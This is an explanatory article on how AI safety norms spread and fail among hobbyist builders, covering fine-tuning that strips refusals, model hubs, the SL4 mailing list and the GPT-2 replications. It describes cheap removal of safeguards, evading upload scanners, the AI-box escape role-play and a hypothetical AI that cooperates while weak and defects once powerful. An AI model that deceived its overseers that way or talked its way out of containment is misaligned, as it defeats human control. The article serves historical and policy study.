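# How safety norms spread and fail among amateur AI builders

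## Who amateur AI builders are and what can bind them

An amateur AI builder, or hobbyist, is a person who makes, alters or runs AI systems without an employer or institution that oversees the work. The term includes skilled people, such as a professional programmer who alters a language model at home. Amateurs have discussed AI on mailing lists since about 2000. They later began to copy, alter and release working systems through model-sharing sites and, most recently, through registries of add-ons for AI agents.

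Some amateur builders, and many outsiders, have tried to get builders to observe safety norms. A safety norm is a shared expectation about what a builder should not make, release or let a system do, whether or not a rule or law backs it. Examples are "do not publish a model that makes sexual images of a real person" and "do not let a program delete files without asking." A company's managers can require employees to follow such norms, but amateurs have no manager, so anyone who wants them to comply needs other methods. These methods differ greatly in who must do the work and how easily a builder can evade them.

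### What amateurs make

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights, which its maker adjusts during training on huge quantities of text or images. Some companies keep the file on their own computers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because the usual definition of open-source AI also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided this account. The omission hardly matters to amateurs, who need only the weights to alter a model.

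The most common alteration is fine-tuning, further training of an existing model on new data to change what it does. A form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power produces a LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that steers a large model towards a style, a subject or a person and leaves the original file unchanged. Other people quantize models, rounding the numbers in them so that the file fits on a home computer. A public table of altered models, *hf derivatives monthly*, shows 134,553 models derived from Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Of these, 94,320 were adapters (the class of file that includes LoRAs), 28,908 were fine-tunes and 9,564 were quantized copies. Adapters made up an even larger share of the models derived from Black Forest Labs' image models, at 37,779 of 38,823.

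Some people alter open-weight models to weaken their safety training. The resulting "uncensored" models seldom refuse requests, and they are easy to find. In autumn 2026, four of the thirty entries on the front page of Hugging Face's *Models* list, which is sorted by what is trending, had "uncensored" or "abliterated" (edited to remove refusals) in their names.

Amateurs also build agents, which are programs in which a language model acts with little supervision, for example by running commands or sending messages. A skill is a downloadable package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability, such as reading its owner's calendar. Writing a skill doesn't require training a model.

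Most of this material passes through model hubs such as Hugging Face or Civitai, where users upload and download models. Code usually sits on sites such as GitHub, where anyone who dislikes a project's direction can fork it, which means copying the code and developing the copy separately under their own rules.

Suppose a hobby novelist wants help with a crime story, but the model she downloaded keeps declining to describe the murder. She writes a hundred sample requests with the kind of answer she wants, fine-tunes the model on them using her gaming graphics card, and gets a version that writes the scene. She uploads it to a hub under a new name, with a one-paragraph description. A stranger in another country compresses it to run on a laptop and uploads the compressed copy, which a third person uses to draft fraudulent letters. The novelist has harmed nobody, and she will probably never learn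 about the letters. Even if she deletes her upload, the stranger's copy will stay online.

### Little money, no permission

The novelist's budget is realistic. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study in the journal *Future Internet*, describes an experiment in which training on a hundred hand-picked examples for about an hour on a consumer graphics card made Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, comply with nearly every unsafe request it had previously refused. In another experiment, researchers used a LoRA to remove most of the safeguards from a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, for under $200. Training a large model from scratch still costs far more than a private individual can afford, but amateurs can start with one that a company has already paid to train.

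Permission is just as easy to get, for a reason that predates the models. The free-software movement has a principle called Freedom 0: anyone may run a program for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, has a similar rule against discriminating between persons or fields of activity, and it accepts the consequence: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too."

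David Gray Widder, a researcher of software ethics, explains the reasoning in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?*. The Free Software Foundation argues that a licence should not ban even the use of software for torture, because nobody could enforce the ban. It also argues that if such bans were enforceable, every author would add a different one (one against war, another against meat production) until no user could comply with all of them and people went back to proprietary products. The second argument has some force for AI models, which amateurs often merge, because a model with four parents might carry four lists of forbidden uses. Widder also reports the opposing view of the Ethical Source Movement, that the people who write software should have a say in how others use it. An amateur who starts from Freedom 0 will tend to regard a safety norm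 as somebody else's preference, and anyone who promotes the norm has to address that first.

### How large the population is

Nobody knows how many amateur builders there are. The available counts cover products, and they mix amateurs' work with everyone else's. Hugging Face's own counter showed 3,192,960 models in autumn 2026. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a count from Stanford's AI Index of over five million AI-related projects on GitHub in late 2025, up from one million in 2020.

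The Hugging Face figure counts repositories, which are version-controlled folders of files, not people. One enthusiast or chip company can own hundreds. Some repositories are now created by software. *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites Hugging Face's autumn survey as finding that an agent program created about one in seven new repositories in September. Downloads are also concentrated in a few repositories. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

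Download counts also don't show how many people use a model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* points out that a user who starts a fresh cloud machine downloads the same model again, and that Hugging Face does not publish per-user figures. The company counted 13 million users in 2025, but that total includes corporate staff and people who only browse.

The closest measure of amateurs is the share of downloads that goes to models from independent or unaffiliated developers. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) puts that share at 17% before 2022 and 39% in 2025. The figures come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025), which tracked 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Much of the independent share belongs to people who quantize, adapt and redistribute models that companies trained, so amateurs have considerable influence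 over which versions ordinary users run.

A fairly short list of accounts supplies most of what people download, which may make it easier to spread a norm. This concentration helps less with harms that don't depend on wide use, since a LoRA of one private individual can do damage with a single download.

### What a hobby community lacks

A company that trains models can control the people who do the work. It can dismiss them, and their contracts settle who owns the result and what they may disclose. Someone reviews a model before release and can stop the release. When something goes wrong, a regulator or an injured person can hold the company responsible, because it has an address and will still exist next year.

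EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out in July 2020 to make a public copy of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had almost none of this in its early years. In *EleutherAI*, members Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe the group as a server on the chat platform Discord that anyone could join. It had no formal membership; people belonged if they considered themselves members. The early participants were mostly software engineers, machine-learning hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They worked unpaid, and some lost interest and left their tasks undone. The group thought carefully about its major releases, but it could not scrutinise everything people discussed in open channels, so it relied on "community norms" there.

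EleutherAI's one means of control over its volunteers was hardware. Members whose projects outgrew a home computer had to request time on the group's shared machines, and the group depended on donors of computing power. Amateur projects of that size therefore still involve people who can refuse them computing power. Someone making a LoRA doesn't need such people, and cheap fine-tuning has made that the typical case. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* similarly concludes that, for altered language models generally, no single provider can enforce a content policy or monitor use.

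### The means that remain

Persuasion takes the least effort to try, but it works only if someone argues with a builder or condemns the work in public, and the builder cares what that person thinks. Builders who hope for a job in the field, or who value the company of a particular forum, have something to lose. An anonymous builder can ignore the argument with almost no consequence and can escape a bad reputation by changing usernames.

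People who maintain a project can also refuse to help users whose purposes they reject. They can decline to answer those users' questions and ban them from the chat room, as the developers of a face-swapping tool told Widder they did. This takes maintainers' time and is somewhat unpleasant. The person they turn away keeps the software but has to solve problems alone or find a forum that will help. That can be a serious obstacle for a beginner but is a minor one for a competent programmer, and a group of competent programmers can fork the project.

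A builder who wants the norm in writing can write or adopt a behavioural-use licence, which permits copying and alteration but forbids listed uses. Enforcing it requires someone who holds the rights, knows who broke the terms, and can afford to sue and is willing to. An anonymous user can break the terms without penalty. Companies are different because, as Widder notes, their lawyers read licences and take them seriously.

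Hosts have more direct power. The staff of a model hub can delete a file, close an account, hide a model from search or impose gating, which requires people to identify themselves or accept terms before downloading. But the host has to find violations among millions of repositories, and it loses users who object. The builder can upload again under another name or on another site, but loses their audience, download counts and comments. Gating is weak because one person who gets access can republish the file without the gate. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* observes that third-party copies often do not require the login that the original publisher did, so their users also avoid being tracked.

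Payment firms usually deal with the host rather than with amateur builders. If a card network threatens to stop processing a site's payments, the host may adopt a rule that years of user complaints had not produced. A host that refuses has to give up card revenue or persuade its customers to pay another way. But a builder who charges nothing can move to a site that takes no payments.

Screening means inspecting uploads, usually with automated tools, for malicious code or forbidden content. The operator of the hub or registry must build the scanner, keep it current and deal with false alarms. Evading the scanner takes some skill, because the uploader has to disguise the offending part. But an uploader who can see the scan results can keep adjusting the file until it passes.

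Courts can fine or imprison even builders who care about neither their reputation nor hosting. But legal enforcement requires more people to act than any other constraint: legislators must define the offence, a victim or investigator must notice it, police must connect an account to a person, and a court must have jurisdiction over that person. A builder who uses a pseudonym and takes some care may avoid prosecution, though the penalty if caught is far heavier than a deleted upload.

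These measures can still be useful even though a determined and competent person can get past nearly all of them. Widder compares them to measures in computer security, which are meant to make harmful uses less likely, less convenient or more costly and aren't expected to stop every attack. How much they achieve depends on what share of would-be misusers are determined rather than casual, which only observation can settle.

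### Four questions for any attempt

Four questions help compare attempts as different as a mailing-list argument and a payment ban: what the norm was, who could enforce it and how much effort that would take, what changed in people's behavior, and where the barred activity went instead.

People write norms down, so a researcher can usually find out what a norm was and who stood behind it. Finding out whether people followed it is harder, and a stated norm is weak evidence that they did. Posting a code of conduct takes almost no effort. The people who publicly endorse one are disproportionately those who would have behaved that way anyway, and most of the relevant acts happen unobserved on private computers. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a 2024 survey of how open-source AI projects document ethical concerns. The survey found that the safeguards in practice were often shallow and inconsistent,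 with few concrete measures against harm.

Better evidence would be a dated count of what builders uploaded before and after a rule, or a comparison between builders who received a message and similar builders who did not. A count can still mislead when the total number of models is growing. 华尔街见闻 reports that Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, so a forbidden type of model could increase in number while shrinking as a share of the site's models.

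Displacement is the movement of a barred activity to another site, project or group. The usual statistics are of little help in detecting it. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* explains that Hugging Face's download figures leave out private deployments and models that people distribute elsewhere. If a host bans something and its own download figures fall, builders may have stopped or may have moved to another site. Displacement can still reduce the activity overall when the new site is hard to find or charges for what the old one gave away. It can also gather the most committed people in a place where nobody objects to what they do.

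## The SL4 and AGI mailing lists, 2000 to about 2011

About twenty years before amateurs could download capable language models, some were planning to write an artificial general intelligence (AGI) from scratch. An AGI is software that could handle any intellectual problem at least as well as a person. These amateurs discussed their ideas on mailing lists, where many expected an AGI to rewrite its own code and soon become far more intelligent than people. Some members therefore promoted a safety norm that nobody should create an AGI before knowing how to make it benevolent.

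### A list for would-be builders

The norm's main advocate was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer and programmer who was twenty when the SL4 list opened. He had already set up a more exclusive list for people who wanted to bring about superhuman intelligence. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) told applicants he didn't know to send him either an intended first post or a reason he should be begging them to join.

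Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first message on SL4 to 6 February 2000. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling an idea about the future is. Some early members ran small software businesses. Greg A (2000), who signed as chief executive of a firm with the slogan "Giving Business A Mind Of Its Own", recommended an automated telephone secretary to the list.

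Yudkowsky was then trying to build an AGI himself, and he published his plans. In May 2000 the Foresight Institute (2000) published his announcement of *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, a long design paper. On 27 July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. The institute stated its purpose in tax filings as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The people who asked other builders for caution were therefore also competing with them, at least in their stated purpose.

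### The visit to Webmind

Ben Goertzel was an obvious person to approach because his New York company, Webmind, was trying to build AGI alongside commercial products. As an employer, he was not strictly an amateur, but he argued with the amateurs as an equal, and nobody on the lists had authority over him.

Yudkowsky visited Webmind in 2000. "His mission? To convince us to maybe stop," Goertzel recalls in his 2025 essay *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. Failing that, Yudkowsky wanted the company to think hard about safety. On the same visit, he showed Goertzel a programming language called Flare, which he was designing for creating AGI. Goertzel still sees this as a contradiction.

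This is an opponent's recollection after 25 years, and messages from the time suggest a somewhat milder aim. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that Goertzel pictured an AI whose intelligence would grow slowly, within a human economy. He hoped to persuade Goertzel that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one. A developer could add that safety margin without stopping work.

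Webmind's staff had already discussed the morality of their software at length on an internal email list. Atkins (2000), in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, forwarded to SL4 a post in which Goertzel described those discussions. Goertzel had no "~big~ concerns" about an AI turning evil through motives of its own. He reasoned that an AI that grew up serving people on the internet would not acquire the aggression that evolution gave animals. He worried more about evil people using AI.

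The post included an extract from Goertzel's forthcoming book. The extract discussed how communities of AI programs might keep their members from acting selfishly. A programmer could make a program compassionate by making its happiness depend partly on the happiness of those it dealt with. But one selfish program in a compassionate community would have an advantage, and others would copy it. A global authority that admitted only compassionate programs could not work, because nobody owns the internet. The remaining option was for compassionate programs to refuse to deal with selfish ones, but Goertzel saw that selfishness is hard to recognise from outside.

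Human builders posed much the same problem. Atkins said there were no "Turing Police" for AI and he saw none developing. Eugene Leitl, who favoured a temporary halt to some research, replied that perhaps there should be.

Webmind continued after the visit until it ran out of money and closed on 2 April 2001. A week later, Goertzel described the bankruptcy in an essay, *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001). After the closure, he continued with a new system, Novamente.

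### What "Creating Friendly AI" asked of a builder

Ten weeks after Webmind closed, the institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length statement of what a careful builder should do. It defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covers such systems however much they later improve, and most of Yudkowsky's demands on builders follow from that.

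Yudkowsky argued that a builder could not rely on the AI staying stupid or believing something false, because either safeguard would fail once the AI became clever enough. The builder should also assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force. A list of permitted acts would not be enough, since no programmer can list every situation in advance. The AI had to work out the friendly action for itself, guided by what its programmers had intended. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into computing equipment to do it. Everyone who hears the story knows at once that this is unfriendly, and the builder's task was to give the AI whatever people use to make that judgement.

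The proposed design made Friendliness the AI's top goal, and the AI would pursue other goals only as far as it expected them to serve Friendliness. If it rewrote itself, it would choose changes it expected to make it friendlier. Yudkowsky added further safeguards, including layered error detection, ethical injunctions and a "flight recorder". One chapter, subtitled "In Case of Singularity, Break Glass", covered precautions against a sudden rise in intelligence.

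He asked much less of governments and of the AI community as a whole. The policy chapter marks regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with a minus sign, and "selective support" with a plus. A builder who accepted all of this would have had much more design work but no duty to stop, keep the work secret or submit it for approval.

Goertzel wrote a blurb calling it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. He also tried to apply it. In March 2002, after Yudkowsky asked for an account of Novamente's goals, Goertzel posted a draft book section to SL4 (Goertzel 2002, *Novamente goal system*). Novamente had no fixed hierarchy of goals, but its developers could approximate one by constantly feeding activation to a goal called MaximizeFriendliness and encouraging the system to treat its other goals as parts of that one.

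He doubted that this would last. If the AI makes a small error while rewriting itself and becomes slightly worse at judging what is friendly, it will use the damaged judgement to guide the next rewrite, and the errors may accumulate. Adding a second goal of never changing the concept of Friendliness would hardly help, because the meaning of any concept in such a system depends on its links to all the others, which also change. Goertzel thought that regular contact with friendly people might keep the AI's concept close to the human one, though he admitted that nobody could demonstrate this. His objection is a serious one, and he had worked out how to build what was proposed.

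### Why Goertzel kept building

The argument continued on the AGI list, the other main forum, where Goertzel and others who were building systems wrote to one another. The main disagreement was over whether a builder can learn AI safety by building. Goertzel accepted that a systematic theory of AI morality might be necessary. But he did not think anyone yet knew enough to write one, and he expected to learn what was missing from experiments with real systems.

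Yudkowsky answered that the experiments could look fine until it was too late. A programmer might believe that morality is enlightened self-interest and build a purely selfish AI. While the AI is weak and depends on the programmer for most of its information, cooperating serves its interests, so it cooperates. The programmer sees the expected good behaviour and grows more confident. Once the AI is far more intelligent than the programmer, cooperating no longer serves its interests, and it stops. No earlier result would have contradicted the programmer's theory. Goertzel's "build it and see" method would mislead programmers if failures are of this kind, but if AIs improve slowly and make visible mistakes on the way, it is how engineers usually learn.

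Yudkowsky proposed a test in which he would show that Goertzel's strategy, applied to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, would wipe out humanity. If Goertzel had failed to spot the flaw, he should admit that he wasn't ready to create a superhuman AI *yet*, though he could go on developing Novamente. Goertzel said he had no time to think about AIXI that week, as he had a funding meeting in half an hour and then a paper on genetics to finish. Yudkowsky replied that fatigue and overwork did not make ignorance less dangerous. He may have been right, but he was asking for a few hours of thought from a man trying to keep his project funded, and he could offer nothing in return.

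Almost everyone's position depended partly on how fast they expected AI to progress. In *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a post to SL4, the Wisconsin scientist Bill Hibbard (2003) quoted Goertzel's distinction between a hard takeoff, in which one system improves itself abruptly, and a soft takeoff, which leaves time for peer review and regulation. Hibbard expected a soft takeoff and wanted governments to regulate AI once machines showed real intelligence. He reported that the institute and most SL4 members preferred no regulation. He was arguing against them, but the minus sign in *Creating Friendly AI* supports his account of the institute's position.

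Goertzel eventually collected his objections in a 2010 essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He accepted that AGI might threaten human existence but rejected the much stronger claim that an AGI without a provably friendly design would probably destroy humanity. He wrote that he had found no clear argument for that claim. In his 2025 essay he adds that a mind picked at random might well care nothing for people, but that developers won't pick one at random, because they will start from human values and give the AI human beings to serve. He also warns that fear could drive development underground, to "the least scrupulous actors", or concentrate control in a small elite. The lists can't be used to check this prediction, since they never barred anyone from building.

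### Moderation and the AI box

The lists' moderators could control only the conversation. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list that preferred advanced subjects to "rehashing the basics", rather than a "free speech" list. Moderators banned at least one member, in 2006, for messages that a later director of the institute called dishonest. A ban took away the person's audience and removed a critic from the place where others might have answered him, but it had no effect on what he did at home.

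Criticizing builders by name also had the awkward side effect of sparing those who wrote nothing down. When Hibbard objected to Yudkowsky's attack on one of his designs, Yudkowsky (2006) explained in *Re: Two draft papers* that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had singled out Hibbard because Hibbard had published the remark in question.

SL4's most unusual teaching method was a role-play. Newcomers often proposed keeping an AI in sealed hardware, where it could only exchange text with its makers, until it convinced them it was safe. Yudkowsky thought a superhuman AI would talk its way out, and members replied that they could always refuse to release it. In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) invited them to test this in a private text chat of at least two hours. He would play the AI and the doubter would play the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper didn't let the AI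 out, Yudkowsky would pay ten dollars.

Timelines lists three of these games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002, David McFadzean in July 2002 and Carl Shulman in August 2005. Each gatekeeper let the AI out. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret. He explained in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002) that members who read them would say they would not have been convinced, and that keeping them secret would make it harder for members to believe themselves immune.

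One member, Michael Wiik, called the protocol ridiculous and asked what it could prove. Yudkowsky replied in the same thread (2002) that the point was to show people that they were wrong to think nothing could persuade them. The games support that claim for the three people who played. They are much weaker evidence about a real AI, because a real gatekeeper would have far stronger reasons to refuse than the ten dollars at stake in the games, while a superhuman AI would presumably argue better than Yudkowsky. The secrecy also prevented other members from judging whether the winning arguments would work outside a game. The exercise could teach builders not to plan on making an AI safe after switching it on.

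### What took hold

Concern about the risk spread furthest. In his 2002 draft, Goertzel called Yudkowsky's worry about uncontrollable AI "very reasonable". Yudkowsky had described him in 2000 as expecting slow growth, but by 2003 Goertzel was predicting a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring. That looks like some movement towards Yudkowsky's view, though the account of his earlier position is Yudkowsky's. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Muehlhauser, the institute's director, and Goertzel, its former research head, began by listing what they agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course.

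There was still little concern outside the lists. Jaan Tallinn, a donor to the institute, told the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky that its most important contribution was pointing out the problem at all. He said that, judging from his own conversations, AI developers "aren't necessarily aware of these issues" (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). The exchange took place eleven years after SL4's first message, and the list had mostly reached people who chose to subscribe to it.

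No shared rule emerged about what to build or publish. The institute had written guidelines for Friendly AI but could not make anyone follow them. Some members thought openness was essential. In *Making HAL Your Pal*, Arctic Fox (2001) pointed readers to SL4's discussions of an open-source, self-improving AI and quoted a programmer, Adrian Tymes, who had told Yudkowsky that nobody could build such a system without publishing notes detailed enough for others to build it too. In 2008, a grant from the institute and a large donation of Novamente's code launched OpenCog, an open-source AGI project under Goertzel. He had become the institute's director of research the year before, according to Timelines. Eleven interns worked on OpenCog that summer.

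No outside project is known to have changed course because of the argument. Webmind continued until it ran out of money, and the description of Novamente gained a paragraph about a goal that its developers could strengthen. The clearest change was at the institute itself, which cancelled Flare in 2003 and stopped emphasising OpenCog before Goertzel stepped down in 2010. In 2013, under its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it turned to mathematical research on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky, who had set out to build an AGI, ended up mostly warning against building one. Safety was one reason, and a lack of programmers was another. In April 2003 he told SL4 that the institute needed "extremely bright" ones.

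A large limitation of this case is that nobody on either list could build the system they were arguing about. Members gave up nothing by promising not to launch a superintelligence, and they endangered nobody if they ignored the norm. The lists can therefore show whether argument changed what people believed, but not whether those beliefs would have held back a builder with a finished system and an audience waiting for it. That could be tested only once amateurs had something to release, as when a later researcher at the same institute persuaded a student not to publish a language model.

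### Where the members went

SL4's members left before anyone tried to close the list. Yudkowsky had moved his writing to Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006, and then to LessWrong, a discussion site that he launched himself in February 2009. LessWrong readers could vote comments up or down, and they could take part without subscribing to a mailing list. The institute was soon recruiting from the site.

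In March 2011 a subscriber proposed formally closing SL4. The response was mixed and muted, and he followed up with figures showing that LessWrong was roughly a thousand times as active. He later unsubscribed, saying that only spam had arrived since his last email. By then, old members cared more about saving the archive.

Goertzel had been organising an annual AGI research conference since 2006, and he went on to develop another system, Hyperon, whose makers hope to give it self-understanding and moral agency. In 2026 he was still defending his views in a long online debate with Liron Shapira, who published it as *dr ben goertzel vs liron shapira* with links to the 2010 essay and the Hyperon project.

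## Two copies of GPT-2 and the founding of EleutherAI

The members of SL4 argued about systems that none of them could build, but in June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had built his own copy of GPT-2. OpenAI, which made the original, had thought it too risky to publish. Leahy planned to release his copy on 1 July unless somebody convinced him not to, and nobody had the authority to stop him.

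### OpenAI's staged release

GPT-2, a language model from the AI laboratory OpenAI, wrote coherent paragraphs by predicting one word after another. Such coherence was unusual enough in February 2019 to make the news. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications" and publish a much smaller version instead. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media among the misuses OpenAI feared.

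OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. In what it called a staged release, it published the 124-million-parameter version in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Between stages, its staff watched online forums for signs of misuse and gave a few universities early access under contract. The plan could work only if others who could build such a model waited too, so the safety norm was that nobody should publish a model as capable as the largest GPT-2 before OpenAI did.

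OpenAI could not enforce this, and many researchers disliked the idea. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, explains part of this hostility. A powerful new capability brings its makers scientific credit as well as posing a risk, so other researchers tend to take a laboratory's warning about its own work as a boast.

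### A copy from a university computer lab

Copying GPT-2 required code, a lot of text and a lot of computing power. OpenAI had published code that Leahy estimated was about 80% of what he needed, and he could collect the text from public web pages. In his technical account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimates that he spent about 200 hours on the project, mostly in a university computer lab in April and May. He had never used this kind of model or the chips he trained it on. Preparing the data and testing the code cost him 600 to 800 euros.

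The training would have cost far more. Leahy told Shevlane that he had used about $43,000 worth of computing power, which Google provided free through a programme that lent its AI chips to researchers. He had nearly given up when the programme's staff asked him for feedback on the hardware. He told them he was trying to copy GPT-2 but would need a much bigger cluster of chips, and they gave him access to one.

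OpenAI's secrecy had attracted him to the project. He distrusted authority, assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and thought of himself as a "curious hacker", drawn to whatever was off limits. "It was much cooler to do something scary, you know?" he told Shevlane. He suspected the same mystique put off established academics and companies, who had more to lose. If he was right, publicly withholding a model attracts less cautious people while discouraging those who are already fairly cautious.

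Leahy first published a long essay explaining why he thought releasing the model would do good, and asked readers to tell him where he was wrong. He said he would publish the model "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to."

### Two conversations and a reversal

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he posted the essay. By the next day he was on a video call with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and some of the people who had built GPT-2. Clark discussed possible misuse in more detail than OpenAI had in public, for example by describing Russia's disinformation campaign on social media during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy came away with a better opinion of OpenAI, whose staff he now saw as "just dudes". He was also somewhat more worried about the model, but he still planned to release it.

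Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Shlegeris conceded that releasing this model would probably do little direct harm, but he worried about the precedent. He expected that someone would eventually build a far more dangerous system and would need time to check it before releasing it. Its makers would be more likely to take that time if the field already respected people who delayed a release, rather than mocking them or rushing out a copy. He saw OpenAI's staged release as an early attempt to create a habit of delaying releases for safety checks, and thought Leahy was about to undermine it.

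Leahy changed his mind at once. He told Shevlane he did not want to become the "famous case" of the first person to go against the norm. Six days after his first essay, he published a second that withdrew the release and said he still stood by most of what he had written.

Clark had argued about the harm this model might do, a question on which there was little evidence and Leahy had already formed an opinion. Shlegeris's argument only required Leahy to accept that dangerous models would come and that habits formed now would carry over to them, whatever the risk from this one. It also helped that Leahy already admired the institute's work. Some commentators at the time thought he gave way mainly because important people had treated him with respect, but OpenAI's staff had done the same, and his call with them had not changed his decision. The argument and the person making it probably both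 mattered, but one case is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

The effort took a few busy people about an hour each. It was possible only because Leahy had announced his plan publicly and given them almost four weeks' notice. Shlegeris later confirmed that he would not have contacted Leahy if the announcement had been private.

### What Leahy gave up

Leahy's model turned out to be much worse than he had thought. He tested it properly with help from OpenAI and published the scores in an *Addendum* to the second essay. The scores measure perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

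| Test text | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

He blamed haste. He had let training text leak into the test text, used measures whose mathematics he did not understand, and published samples from a half-trained model. He now thought that his copy was no more dangerous as a text generator than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

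Leahy's decision is weaker evidence that persuasion worked if he gave up very little by withholding a weak model. He may even have gained, since someone who announces a historic release and then finds that the model doesn't work has reason to want an honourable way out. In the addendum, he replied that other people could still use the model as a shortcut, starting from his weights to train a better one with less computing power. He also believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix. He was "very tempted" to continue but was holding back for now. Rowan Zellers, who led a similar project at the University of Washington, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right and might have succeeded with another month and more money.

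So he mainly gave up the chance to make an improved version. That is a real sacrifice for an enthusiast, but a smaller one than withholding a finished, full-strength model, and nobody knows whether he would have done that. He had also published his code, instructions for assembling the training text, and a smaller model, which was slightly larger than OpenAI's 345-million-parameter version (later counted by OpenAI as 355 million), so anyone with enough hardware could have continued the work.

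### The copy from Brown University

On 22 August, about ten weeks after Leahy's withdrawal, two graduate students at Brown University put a working copy of GPT-2 online. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports scores similar to OpenAI's on most of the test texts. Shevlane places the model slightly below the largest GPT-2 and above the 774-million-parameter version, which OpenAI had just released.

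The students wanted to show that GPT-2 was easy to copy. They argued that OpenAI's plan relied on specialist knowledge being scarce, but they had managed without it as master's students with no experience of language models, so many other people could too. They added that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so if malicious people could get such a model anyway, withholding it mostly hurt the people trying to catch them.

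The students were right about the knowledge, but they understated the importance of money. Copying GPT-2 was easy for a competent student if Google provided the computing power. Their post put the cost of training at about $50,000, but they told Shevlane that they had used $500,000 worth of computing power, free from the same Google programme. They wasted most of it, since they did ten training runs and the first was the best. An early version of the post gave the larger figure. After a reader asked whether "you can too" applied to people with half a million dollars to spare, the students removed the figure because they thought it was misleading. Aaron Gokaslan thought a patient person could copy the model for under $10,000.

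Nobody at OpenAI had the kind of conversation with the students that had persuaded Leahy. The students had emailed the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions and received no reply, and they did not tell the policy team their plans. Solaiman and colleagues admit that OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far the various attempts to copy GPT-2 had progressed. A conversation might have failed anyway, because the students had set out to discredit staged release, whereas Leahy had asked people to argue with him.

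Google was in a much stronger position, since it could have refused to provide the chips. According to Gokaslan, the programme's staff were happy to help and asked only that the students release the model quietly, to avoid another burst of publicity like the one around Leahy. Google had a commercial reason to be generous, because for a while its chips were the easiest to train this kind of model on, and every published copy advertised them.

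Companies followed the norm more closely than the students did. Hugging Face, then a maker of chatbots, said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI had. The Israeli company AI21 also waited, although it considered the danger exaggerated. The chip maker Nvidia published code for a model several times larger but withheld the weights. An OpenAI employee attributed this to fear of bad publicity. The software company Salesforce departed from the norm in September by releasing a model slightly larger than GPT-2.

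OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. The company said it was completing its original plan so that the field would have a test case, though an employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. OpenAI had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code for doing either and no strong evidence of misuse. The people discussing misuse seemed to understand little about machine learning, but OpenAI's staff could watch only public forums and could not rule out less visible work by criminals or governments.

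Shevlane calls the staged release a "partial success" because a malicious person could not download anything comparable for roughly four to seven months. It is hard to identify a harm that this delay prevented. The delay gave OpenAI time to build a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but OpenAI did not consider that accurate enough to use alone.

### The arithmetic of many deciders

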